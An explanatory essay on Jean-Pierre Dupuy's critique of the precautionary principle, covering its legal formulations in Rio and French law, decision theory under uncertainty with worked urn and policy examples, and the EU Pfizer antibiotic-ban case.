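# Dupuy's critique of the precautionary principle

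## The precautionary principle and Dupuy's challenge to it

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental and health policy which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave or irreversible harm. It is the best-known legal answer to the question of how a society should act against a disaster that has never happened and whose probability nobody can state. Lawmakers first used the principle against pollution, then extended it to food, medicines and chemicals, and it now figures in arguments over advanced AI. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks it is the wrong answer. He argues that it is ordinary probabilistic risk management under another name, and that it fails exactly when a catastrophe has no precedent.

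The precautionary principle grew out of regret over waiting for proof of harm before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because nobody had proved a link to lung disease. By the time scientists had the proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. According to Bourguignon (2015) in *The precautionary principle*, an analysis for members of the European Parliament, German lawmakers included an early version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip* or "foresight principle", in their air-pollution legislation in the 1970s. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* traces the principle to a Swedish act of 1969, under which the authorities could impose a ban if a risk was not too remote, without having to show that harm would occur.

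Governments sometimes acted early. In 1974 scientists suggested that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Some countries began to restrict them in 1977, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol provided for phasing them out. Bourguignon lists this response among the cases where authorities applied the principle, at least to a degree.

### The wording in law

The reference text for the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off "cost-effective" measures to protect it. This rules out one reason for delay but leaves governments free to delay for others, such as a measure costing too much for what it achieves.

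France adopted the principle in the Barnier law of 2 February 1995. In the English text given in *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), the "absence of certainties", judged by the science and technology of the day, "must not delay the adoption of effective and proportionate preventive measures" against "a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment". The measures must come "at an economically acceptable cost". To be proportionate, a measure should fit the gravity of the danger, the evidence for it and the cost of acting.

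The Rio text covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, while the French text requires it to be grave *and* irreversible. As Sainteny (2020) points out in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, the French rule therefore excludes damage that is grave but reversible, or irreversible but slight. He also stresses the phrase about current knowledge because it protects officials from hindsight, since nobody may judge what a ministry did in 2000 by what scientists had learned by 2020.

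Sainteny also counts the condition about cost as a French addition, which is only half right. The French version of the Rio Declaration has *mesures effectives* (effective measures), with no mention of cost, but the English version has "cost-effective". Cost-effectiveness is still a different condition from acceptable cost. A cost-effective measure reaches a given goal cheaply, however expensive the goal, whereas a requirement of acceptable cost limits the total cost.

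Ten years after the Barnier law, the principle entered the French constitution. The *Loi constitutionnelle no 2005-205 du 1er mars 2005* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2005) added a reference to the Charter for the Environment to the preamble. In the Constitutional Council's English version, *Charter for the Environment*, Article 5 applies when damage, "albeit unpredictable in the current state of scientific knowledge", may harm the environment seriously and irreversibly. The French word is *incertaine*, uncertain, which is weaker than "unpredictable". Public authorities must then assess the risk and adopt "temporary measures commensurate with the risk involved". The article places this duty only on public authorities, not on companies or private persons. Sainteny adds that it does not cover public health, although European judges have extended the principle in EU law to health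 and food.

### Weak, moderate and strong forms

The precautionary principle has no agreed version. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a count of nineteen and arranges the principle's applications on a scale from weak to strong. The versions differ in how much evidence of danger they require before anyone acts, what the authorities should then do, and who has to prove what. For example, if a few laboratory results linked a new pesticide to bee deaths and others pointed the other way, versions could differ on whether that was enough evidence to act.

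Under the weak form, uncertainty does not excuse delay. The minister may restrict the pesticide now but does not have to, and she may not defend inaction by citing the lack of proof. The Rio wording and the Barnier law both take this form, though the Barnier law sets tighter conditions.

Under the moderate form, reasonable grounds for concern justify provisional measures. The European Commission adopted this form in a 2000 communication. If a preliminary scientific evaluation finds such grounds, the authorities may act after considering the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Their measures must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and subject to review as new data come in. The minister might suspend the pesticide for two seasons and pay for field trials. Article 5 of the French Charter is also moderate, since it combines temporary measures with a duty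 to assess the risk.

The strong form withholds permission for an activity until it is shown to be safe. Its usual source is a statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, where some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The maker of the pesticide would have to show that it does not harm bees before selling it. The participants did not go quite that far. They asked for every alternative to be examined, "including no action", but did not call for a ban in every doubtful case. Bourguignon reports that most experts deny that the principle requires bans or a reversed burden of proof.

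Most of the familiar criticism of the precautionary principle is aimed at its strong form. Critics argue that because nobody can prove complete safety, a regulator could use the principle to block anything, including vaccines and antibiotics. Dupuy, by contrast, criticizes the Barnier law, one of the mildest versions in force, as too weak for the dangers he has in mind. He and Grinbaum describe the law as caught between economic calculation and an awareness that the conditions for making decisions have changed radically.

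In practice, these distinctions are less clear. Garnett and Parsons reviewed fifteen pieces of EU legislation and court decisions and found that lawmakers had followed the Commission's guidance unevenly. Judges were more consistent and tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard before accepting a precautionary measure. Bourguignon reproduces a table that places versions of the principle on a scale of probabilities. The Rio Declaration is at the end where proof is nearly complete, and a 1990 declaration on the North Sea is much lower, where evidence is only beginning to accumulate. The principle is meant for dangers whose probability nobody knows, so it is odd to rank its versions by probability, and this lends Dupuy's complaint some plausibility.

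### Risk, uncertainty and probability

In statutes, "risk" means any danger. Economists often use the word more narrowly, for a danger whose probability someone can estimate from observed frequencies, and the argument about precaution depends on this narrower sense. For example, an insurer that has counted burglaries in a city for thirty years can estimate how likely a flat there is to be burgled next year and price a policy accordingly.

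Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight, means that the probability of an outcome cannot be estimated. For example, a couple who want to open the first Georgian restaurant in a small town have no earlier ones from which to estimate their chance of success. Dupuy and Grinbaum credit the distinction between risk and uncertainty to Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who proposed it independently in 1921.

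The couple can still assign a subjective probability to the restaurant's success. This is a measure of how strongly a person believes something, and it doesn't have to be based on observed frequencies. If the wife gives the restaurant a 70 per cent chance of surviving its first year, she should be willing to pay up to 70 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if it does. Her brother may say 30 per cent on the same evidence without making an arithmetical mistake. In the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory of choice on subjective probabilities. Dupuy and the economists disagree first about whether any of Knight's distinction survives that theory.

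Dupuy also distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from what he calls objective uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a person does not know, and more knowledge could in principle remove it. For example, a traveller unsure when the last train leaves can look at the timetable. Objective uncertainty lies in the situation itself and is neither chance nor a gap in anyone's knowledge. Dupuy finds it in singular events, which have no earlier instances from which anyone could estimate their probability. Much of his case depends on this third kind of uncertainty, whose existence is open to doubt.

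Prevention is action against a danger whose existence and frequency are established. Wearing a seat belt is prevention, because police accident counts show how often crashes happen. Precaution is action taken while the existence of the danger is still in question. A forager who cannot identify a mushroom, and has heard that it has a poisonous lookalike, takes a precaution by not cooking it until a pharmacist has checked it. Her measure is temporary and demands little of her, and she also tries to find out whether the mushroom is safe, much as the French Charter requires of public authorities. A report to the French prime minister in 2000, by Philippe Kourilsky and Geneviève Viney, drew the same distinction, applying precaution to potential risks and prevention to known ones.

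People often confuse prevention with precaution. Sainteny gives the example of the Paris–Dakar rally. In January 2000, one of its organisers invoked the precautionary principle to defend a cancellation over terrorist threats on the route, arguing that one should abstain when in doubt. Sainteny objects that the threat was known, which makes the cancellation prevention or plain prudence, and that precaution does not mean abstaining. In his view, a precautionary organiser would have changed the route or hired more guards. But although the organisers knew the threat existed, they could hardly have known its frequency, so the case falls somewhere between prevention and precaution. The European Commission has conceded, in a passage that the OECD quotes, that it is difficult to draw a sharp line between the two because science always involves some doubt.

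French law imposes stricter duties for prevention than for precaution. Article 3 of the Charter obliges everyone, including companies, to avoid or at least limit damage to the environment, and the measures need not be temporary. Sainteny observes that this stricter duty attracts hardly any of the criticism that precaution does.

### Dupuy and his three charges

Dupuy describes himself on Stanford University's page *Jean-Pierre Dupuy* as a French philosopher with a background in mathematics and logic. He founded a centre for philosophical research at the École Polytechnique in Paris and for decades has taught part of each year at Stanford. His argument reflects his training, as he first argues with economists and decision theorists in their own terms and then turns to metaphysics.

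Dupuy's main statement of the case is *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé. Quand l'impossible est certain* (2002), whose subtitle means "when the impossible is certain". M. B. DeBevoise and Mark Anspach translated it as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). According to the account in the journal *Futuribles* that accompanies Delannoy's review of the book, *Tenir l'impossible pour certain*, its starting point is an idea from Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial society, that the prevailing model of development carries the seeds of its own destruction. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy writes of catastrophes that threaten, singly or together, to wipe out the human race, and that humans alone would cause. His proposed remedy, *catastrophisme éclairé* ("enlightened doomsaying" in English), is to treat the catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it.

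Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, both then at the École Polytechnique, wrote *Living with Uncertainty* in 2005. It is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. They worried less about toxic particles than about an ambition they saw in the field to set off complex, self-organising processes that engineers would not control. They expected future engineers to measure success by how much their creations surprised them.

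Both authors draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* called for an ethics fit for a technological age. Jonas held that when the stakes are this high, weighing outcomes by their probabilities is irresponsible, and that people must focus on the worst case and ensure it never happens.

Dupuy brings three charges against the precautionary principle, the first two of them set out most fully with Grinbaum:

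1. Precaution reduces to calculation, because once economists may give any unknown danger a subjective probability, they handle it by the same analysis of costs and benefits as a known one.
2. Precaution misjudges the kind of uncertainty people face, because its wording treats uncertainty as a gap that research could fill, when the uncertainty about an unprecedented catastrophe lies in the situation itself.
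3. Precaution mistakes what stops people from acting, which, as Dupuy (2013), in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying*, argues, is their inability to believe that the worst will happen, even when they know that it will.

Each of these charges could be right or wrong independently of the others. The complaint about calculation concerns how economists and officials apply the principle, and it may not apply to a judge who asks only for plausible evidence of a hazard. The complaint about uncertainty has some support in the text of the Charter, which pairs temporary measures with risk assessment as though an expert could always resolve the uncertainty. The complaint about belief is a claim about psychology and politics. Even if it were true of every government, the principle could still be a sound rule for anyone who already takes the danger seriously.

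## Does precaution reduce to calculating costs and benefits?

Dupuy and Grinbaum's complaint about calculation depends on a change in how economists understood probability between the 1920s and the 1950s. Their argument has five steps:

1. The precautionary principle applies where the evidence yields no probability for a danger, and its supporters treat the missing probability as a gap in knowledge.
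2. When Kourilsky and Viney separated "known" from "potential" risks, they repeated Knight and Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty.
3. Since Savage, economists have been able to fill every such gap with a subjective probability.
4. They then use this probability just as they would use one taken from accident records.
5. Precaution and prevention therefore call for the same calculation.

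In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists the good and bad results of a measure, puts a value on each, multiplies each value by the probability of that result and adds everything up. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that most applications of the precautionary principle amount to "little more than a glorified version" of this procedure. In a parallel paper on climate change, they credit the principle's supporters with seeing that new threats need special treatment, but they don't think the principle can provide it.

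### How a missing probability becomes a number

The Barnier law treats uncertainty as a gap in knowledge. It refers to certainties that are absent "given the current state" of science, which suggests that later science might supply them. Dupuy and Grinbaum predict that any precautionary policy will include an order for more research, as the French Charter in effect does.

Kourilsky and Viney's distinction matches Knight's less exactly. Kourilsky and Viney asked whether a danger exists, while Knight asked whether anyone can estimate its probability. Geologists may be sure that a volcano above a town will erupt again but know of too few past eruptions to estimate how soon. The volcano is a known danger for Kourilsky and Viney and an uncertain one for Knight. This difference does little to weaken the argument, because a subjective probability can express doubt about whether a danger exists as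 well as about how often it occurs.

The argument depends on Savage's theory. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to allow a technology that nobody has used before. She has no accident records, but an economist can still work out her estimate of the risk by offering her imaginary bets. She can choose to win a prize if the technology turns out to be dangerous, or to win the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn with 50 red balls in 100. She chooses the urn. If only one ball in the urn is red, she bets on the technology being dangerous instead. At some number in between, say 8, she finds the two bets equally attractive, so her subjective probability that the technology is dangerous is 8 per cent.

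Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had such a number for every event and chose the option with the best average result, weighted by those numbers. One of his conditions is that if she would prefer the train to the car when it rains, and also when it doesn't, she should prefer the train when she doesn't know whether it will rain. But consistency doesn't make her 8 per cent well founded. Some decision theorists reject Savage's conditions and propose rules that don't require a single probability for each event.

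An economist can handle doubt about the probability itself in the same way. If the minister thinks the chance of danger is either 2 or 14 per cent, and finds both equally plausible, the economist averages the two and gets 8 per cent again. This is what Dupuy and Grinbaum mean when they complain that Savage's theory erases the difference between a risk and "the risk of risk". If the minister must decide once and for all, only the average matters, and she should decide as she would if long experience had shown the chance of danger to be 8 per cent.

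### Two urns

Dupuy and Grinbaum illustrate the role of subjective probability with two urns, adapted from a 1961 paper by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains ten red balls and ten black ones. Urn B also contains twenty balls, but the bettor does not know how many are red. He chooses an urn, names a colour and wins if he draws a ball of that colour.

Urn B could contain any number of red balls from 0 to 20. If the bettor gives each of these 21 mixes the same weight, the average share of red is one half. His chance of drawing red is therefore 0.5 from either urn, and under Savage's theory he should not care which one he gets. Most people nevertheless prefer the urn whose mix they know. Dupuy and Grinbaum also write that anyone who calculates will end up preferring urn B, but this is true only of a bettor who thinks one colour more likely than the other. As they acknowledge,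 a bettor who thinks the colours equally likely is indifferent.

Now suppose that the bettor draws twice, putting the first ball back before he draws again, and wins only if both balls are red. With urn A his chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With urn B it depends on the mix. If the urn holds *k* red balls, the chance is (*k*/20)², and the average over the 21 mixes is:

(0² + 1² + 2² + … + 20²) / (21 × 20²) = 2,870 / 8,400 ≈ 0.34

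The chance is higher with urn B because the mixes with many red balls raise the average more than the mixes with few lower it. The bettor always wins if the urn has 20 red balls and always loses if it has none, so his average chance across these two mixes is 0.5, twice his chance with urn A. Even if he knows that urn B has at least one ball of each colour, as Dupuy and Grinbaum describe it, his chance is 0.325.

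The urns differ because a bettor can learn something about urn B, but not urn A, from the first ball drawn. After one red ball from urn B, the probability that the next will be red rises from 0.5 to about 0.68. With urn A it stays at 0.5. A bettor who may watch one draw before he bets on the next should therefore choose urn B and bet on the colour he has just seen.

Dupuy and Grinbaum claim that once someone has assigned a subjective probability, the case is no different from one in which the probability was known from the start. This holds for a single bet that nobody can revise, but not when the bettor can learn something before committing, as Savage's own calculation shows.

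### The value of waiting

The minister's technology shows how much this can matter. Suppose it brings a benefit of €10 billion if it is safe and a loss of €90 billion if it is dangerous. With an 8 per cent chance of danger, allowing it at once is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2, or €2 billion. A permanent ban is worth zero, so an analyst who considered only those two options would tell her to allow the technology.

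But she could also wait a few years while scientists find out whether the technology is dangerous. If it is safe, she allows it late and gains 8, because the delay loses 2 in benefits. If it is dangerous, she bans it and neither gains nor loses. Waiting is therefore worth 0.92 × 8, or 7.36. If the 2 were instead the cost of the research, and she had to pay it whatever the scientists found, waiting would still be worth 7.2.

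Another technology has the same stakes but a long record, which shows that 8 projects in 100 end in disaster through bad luck that no inspection can foresee. The minister would learn nothing by waiting. She would lose part of the benefit and face the same danger afterwards, so a delay would leave her with only 0.16. She should go ahead at once. The best decision is different from before, even though the probability and the stakes are the same.

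| Decision | Value if the chance of danger is 8% | Value if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the technology at once | 2 | −2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, allow it only if safe | 7.36 | 7.04 |
| Wait, learn nothing, allow it anyway | 0.16 | −3.76 |
| Ban it for good | 0 | 0 |

The minister can decide to wait for the research without knowing the precise probability of danger, because waiting is better than immediate approval whenever that probability is above roughly 2.2 per cent. A colleague who puts it at 12 per cent would agree with her about waiting, but if there were no research to wait for, he would want a ban and she would not.

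Dupuy is right that an economist can treat precaution as a calculation, but that doesn't mean precaution and prevention lead to the same policy. An economist who includes learning in the calculation can recommend a temporary halt and a research programme, which is close to what Article 5 of the French Charter requires.

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the example it is 7.2, the difference between waiting to learn the truth and waiting to learn nothing. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea into environmental economics in 1974, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. They studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. Waiting leaves a developer free to build later, but building today permanently destroys a wilderness that people may come to value more. An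 analyst who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will therefore approve too many irreversible projects, even if he is not averse to risk.

The argument depends on irreversibility. If the minister could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 5, immediate approval would be worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5, or 8.8. She should not wait in that case, because she could learn from using the technology and would lose little if it proved dangerous.

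The prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich worked out when it does. In their model, which fits greenhouse gases, people consume a good now and again later, the damage depends on their total consumption, and scientists find out in between how harmful it is. The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on consumption today. People can consume more now because they will be able to adapt once they know the facts. But they will also take larger risks later if the news is good, which makes their future more variable and gives them a reason to consume less now.

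Gollier and his colleagues found that restraint wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how strongly someone prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Prudence measures how strongly someone saves in response to a less certain future. If *u* is the utility a person gets from consumption, the condition is:

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′)

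Economists often use utility functions in which a single number, relative risk aversion, describes a person's attitude to risk. For these functions, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Many economists assume it is higher, in which case the prospect of learning would justify *less* restraint today. The minister's case is simpler because her choice is all or nothing and she cannot undo it. Waiting is better for her even if she is neither prudent nor averse to risk.

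### When the disaster is the only lesson

Dupuy would probably reply that no such research is possible for the dangers he has in mind. In his contribution to the European Commission's workshop report *Nanotechnologies* (2004), he argued that complex systems withstand all sorts of shocks up to a tipping point and then change abruptly. With such systems, he wrote, "the alarm signals go off only when it is too late". He added that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to let them run. In such cases, only the disaster itself would show whether the technology was dangerous.

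If he is right, the example counts against the economists. A minister who can learn nothing by waiting should not wait, since waiting is worth 0.16 and immediate approval is worth 2. The calculation favoured a pause when scientists could detect the danger, and now favours going ahead because they cannot. Immediate approval is better than a ban only if the chance of danger is below 10 per cent. The estimate is 8 per cent, but nobody can show that 8 is a better guess than 12. Dupuy therefore has good reason to distrust the calculation for an unprecedented danger of this kind.

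But research can be worth waiting for even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose a test detects some share of dangerous technologies and never raises a false alarm. Waiting for the result is worth 0.16 plus 7.2 times that share, which is more than 2 once the test catches about 26 per cent of the dangerous cases. With these stakes, Dupuy would have to show that scientists would miss roughly three-quarters of the dangerous cases.

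He has not shown that for unprecedented dangers in general. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer in 1974 did not have to wait for its destruction, because they understood the reactions well enough to see what the gases might do. But the hole that British scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985 was a surprise, which fits Dupuy's account of systems that change abruptly.

The kind of research matters too. If any danger from the minister's technology would appear only past a tipping point, a small pilot will run smoothly whether or not the technology is dangerous, so its success should not reassure her much. She might learn more from research into how the technology could fail, provided that someone knows where to look.

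### Proportionate to what?

Dupuy and Grinbaum also object to the Barnier law's demand for "proportionate" measures at an acceptable cost. They argue that if the damage is unknown, nobody can tell whether it will be grave or irreversible, which measure would be proportionate to it ("by what coefficient?"), or what adequate prevention would cost. They add that if the cost turned out to be unacceptable, the law provides no way to choose between the health of the economy and preventing the catastrophe.

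This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that precaution reduces to calculation. Economists can work out what a proportionate measure is if they can fill every gap with a subjective probability. In the minister's case, waiting for research that is certain to reveal the truth is worth 7.36 and immediate approval is worth 2, so she should pay at most 5.36 for the research, and a more expensive programme would be disproportionate. If economists cannot fill the gaps, the word "proportionate" may be empty, but precaution does not reduce to calculation in that case.

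Dupuy and Grinbaum could answer that officials must either accept subjective probabilities and end up doing cost-benefit analysis, or reject them and have no way to judge whether a measure is proportionate. This is a better argument than either complaint alone, but officials can know a lot without a probability. They may know how bad a disaster would be without knowing whether it will happen. Doctors don't know whether a particular use of antibiotics on farms will make a drug useless in hospitals, but they know what losing the drug would mean. Officials can also compare two measures. If a limit on spraying would protect bees as well as a ban would, the ban is disproportionate however likely the harm is. The French economist Olivier Godard defends proportionality against Dupuy in more depth.

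Choosing between protecting the economy and preventing the catastrophe is harder, because it requires a judgement about how much danger a society should accept, which cannot be derived from estimates of probability.

### What European officials and judges require

Some passages in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) strongly support Dupuy and Grinbaum's claim about practice. The Commission places precaution within ordinary risk management and applies the same criteria to it as to dangers that scientists have fully assessed. It insists that precaution is "no excuse for derogating from the general principles of risk management". Officials weighing costs and benefits must consider both the short and the long term, and include an economic cost-benefit analysis where this is appropriate and possible.

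The Commission's rule on consistency supports Dupuy even more clearly. Under it, officials who lack data on a danger should take measures similar in nature and scope to those already in force in equivalent areas where the data are complete. A regulator with little information about a new pesticide would model precaution on prevention by looking at how colleagues had dealt with well-studied ones. The method is reasonable for pesticides, but an event unlike any other may have no equivalent area to copy.

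Other passages count against Dupuy, because the Commission does not require officials to quantify a risk before acting on it. Officials may not justify inaction by citing a lack of scientific proof of cause and effect, a measured relation between dose and response, or an estimate of the probability of harm. They should also take account of minority views held by credible scientists. The Commission cites a world trade dispute over growth hormones, in which an appeal body rejected the view that a risk assessment had to be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk.

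The Commission also distinguishes precaution from the safety margins that scientists build into their estimates. When toxicologists set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, for instance, they apply a safety factor whose size depends on how uncertain the data are. The precautionary principle applies when the data are too poor to set such a factor, for example when scientists suspect a causal link but have not demonstrated it.

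The Commission says officials should consider whether a measure would work and whether the public would accept it, as well as its economic costs and benefits. They should also give the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. A measure could therefore fail an economic cost-benefit test and still be justified.

The Commission partly answers the question about the coefficient. It measures proportionality against the level of protection a society has chosen, so officials don't need to estimate the damage to apply it. Politicians first decide how much risk is acceptable. Officials then look for a measure that achieves this level, preferring less restrictive ones where they would work equally well. They must not aim at zero risk, though in some cases a total ban may be the only possible response. Von Schomberg (2012), a European Commission official writing in a personal capacity,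 similarly reserves the principle for potential harm that would be unacceptable if it happened. This test depends on how bad the outcome would be, without discounting it by its probability.

The answer is incomplete, because an official still needs some idea of how likely the harm is to judge whether a measure keeps the risk acceptable. The official therefore does a rougher version of the same calculation, using words like "plausible" and "remote" instead of percentages.

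The European Union's Court of First Instance tested these ideas in a case that the drug company Pfizer brought against the Council, which represents the member states' governments (case T-13/99). In December 1998 the Council had banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in low doses to speed growth. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Since the 1970s many scientists had argued that bacteria in farm animals could become resistant to such drugs and pass their resistance on to humans through food. Doctors might then lose drugs they needed against dangerous diseases. Nobody had proved the link when the Council imposed the ban.

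The Commission's scientific committee considered the evidence against virginiamycin insufficient and did not advise a ban. Pfizer argued that the Council had pursued an unrealistic goal of "zero risk" and acted out of political expediency. The judges rejected all of the company's claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's case summary (UNEP 2002).

According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges held that a public authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency of the matter allows. It may depart from its scientific advisers' opinion, but only after carefully and impartially examining the evidence, including the advisers' reasoning. The final decision belongs to the authority because it bears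 the political responsibility. The judges concluded that the ban was not disproportionate to the aim of protecting human health.

In a parallel case, the producer of bacitracin zinc, another of the four drugs, complained that the Council had banned it without consulting the committee at all. The court upheld that ban too, because the Council already had evidence about other antibiotics of the same class and was entitled to treat the class as a whole. This is an example of the Commission's rule on consistency, which could be applied only because there were similar drugs to compare.

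*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the judges' view that a risk assessment should establish the "degree of probability" of harmful effects and how serious they would be. But the judges did not require conclusive evidence of either, and they let the ban on virginiamycin stand without proof that the drug's use on farms led to resistance in humans. The Council needed scientific support for the claim that the danger was real. Dupuy and Grinbaum are right that European precaution includes a comparison of costs and benefits, but officials may act without first quantifying their uncertainty.

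The court also set a lower limit, holding that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. European courts have kept this limit, and a law firm's note on pesticides, Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), restates it in almost the same words. Dupuy and Grinbaum, however, take Kourilsky and Viney's "potential" risks to be hypothetical and only a matter of conjecture. In European law, a danger of that kind doesn't justify precaution, because there has to be some evidence, even if it falls well short of proof.

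This is a more serious problem for Dupuy's catastrophes than cost-benefit analysis is. Pfizer's opponents could point to decades of research on resistant bacteria. Dupuy and Grinbaum feared that nanotechnology would create a self-organising process that would escape its makers. In 2002, someone with that fear would have had mostly theoretical arguments, which a court could dismiss as conjecture before anyone had calculated costs and benefits.

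## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

Dupuy and Grinbaum's argument that precaution reduces to calculation relies on Savage, whose theory lets an economist fill any gap in knowledge with a single subjective probability. But decision theorists have also worked out rules for people who cannot settle on one probability, or who think it would be dishonest to pick one. If any of these rules is a reasonable way to be careful, precaution doesn't need the single probability that Dupuy thinks it tacitly assumes.

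The simplest rule is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The minister's technology is worth €10 billion if it is safe and −€90 billion if it is dangerous, and a ban is worth 0. Under maximin she bans it without needing any probability. But she would also ban it if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the benefit were a thousand times larger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder example, in which one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, giving up 8 in the good case to gain 1 in the bad one. This would arguably be absurd if she were 99 per cent sure of the good case. Defenders of maximin therefore either soften the rule or restrict when it applies.

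### A range of probabilities

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a softer rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. It explains why most people, offered Ellsberg's two urns, would rather bet on the one they know is half red and half black. No single probability fits that preference. A bettor who prefers the known urn whether betting on red or on black must give each color a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1.

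Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the bettor has a whole set of probabilities in mind and judges each bet by the least favourable of them:

value of *f* = min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)]

Here *f* is an option, *u* gives the utility of each outcome and *C* is the set of probabilities the person takes seriously. E_P is the option's average utility under one member *P* of that set. Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. If the unknown urn could hold any mix, the lowest average utility of a bet on red is zero, because the urn may contain no red balls. The same is true of a bet on black. A bet on the known urn wins half the time, so the bettor prefers that urn for either colour.

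Suppose the minister's advisers will say only that the chance of danger, *p*, is between 0 and 30 per cent. On average, allowing the technology is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*. That is 10 if *p* is 0 and −20 if *p* is 0.3. The lower figure is worse than a ban, so she refuses to allow the technology.

Only the top of the range affects this decision. She refuses whenever it is above 10 per cent, so her advisers only have to agree on whether they can rule out a probability of danger higher than that. If they settled on a single probability, she would be following Savage's rule. If they could rule out nothing between 0 and 100 per cent, her worst average would be −90 and she would be following maximin.

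The two rules give different advice once the minister can wait for research:

| Decision | Worst outcome | Worst average (danger 0–30%) | Best average (danger 0–30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the technology at once | −90 | −20 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, allow it only if safe | 0 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, allow it anyway | −90 | −21.4 | 8 |
| Ban it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, waiting to learn the truth is no better than a permanent ban, since the worst outcome is 0 either way. If she had to pay 2 for the research whatever it found, maximin would favour the ban, because she might pay 2 and gain nothing. Under maxmin expected utility, the research would still be worth 3.6 in the worst case, so she should pay for it. Maxmin expected utility is closer than maximin to what Article 5 of the French Charter requires.

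Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved, in a theorem like Savage's, that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if she had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by the one that is worst for that option. All but two of the conditions are classical, such as that she can rank any two options and that her rankings aren't circular.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion condition concerns blends of options. Suppose a bettor finds bets on red and black equally attractive when the urn's mix of the two colours is unknown. If he tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name, he has a one-half chance of winning whatever the mix. The condition requires him to like this blend at least as much as either bet alone, whereas Savage's theory requires him to be indifferent.

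Gilboa and Schmeidler also weaken a condition called independence. Under the classical version, a person who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mix of *f* and any third option to the same mix of *g* and that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option has the same result whatever happens. Mixing in a bet on black may reasonably change the ranking because it can offset the uncertainty of a bet on red, which a sure payment cannot do.

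This theorem undercuts the claim that a consistent person must have a single probability for every danger. A follower of Savage would object that someone without one can turn down a certain gain. Suppose a dealer offers the minister a ticket that pays €100 if the technology is safe, and another that pays €100 if it is dangerous. If she puts the probability of danger between 0 and 30 per cent, she will pay at most €70 for the first ticket and nothing for the second. If the dealer offers them one at a time, at €80 and €10, she turns down both, even though together they cost €90 and are certain to pay €100.

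She avoids this mistake if she considers both tickets together, because the uncertainty then cancels out. Ministries often decide such things one at a time, in different departments, so the objection has some practical force. But it doesn't restore Dupuy and Grinbaum's claim, since a minister can choose to accept this drawback.

### How much weight should the worst case get?

A minister who looks only at the bottom of each range ignores everything else her advisers tell her. In a more flexible version, known as α-maxmin, she takes both ends into account and gives the worst average a weight α between 0 and 1:

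value of *f* = α × (worst average) + (1 − α) × (best average)

For the technology, this weighted average is α × (−20) + (1 − α) × 10, or 10 − 30α. If she must choose between approval and a permanent ban, she refuses once α exceeds one third. If she can also wait to learn the truth, waiting is worth 8 − 2.4α, which is better than approval once α exceeds about 7 per cent. Someone only slightly inclined to caution should therefore wait for good research, and how cautious she ought to be matters much more when no research is possible.

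The weight α describes how the minister responds to not knowing the probability. An α of one third does not mean that she thinks the worst case has one chance in three of being right. The distinction can be hard to see from the outside, because three people can value approval at −5 for different reasons: a minister with a range of 0 to 30 per cent and an α of one half, a colleague who looks only at the worst case but whose range stops at 15 per cent, and an economist who uses a single probability of 15 per cent.

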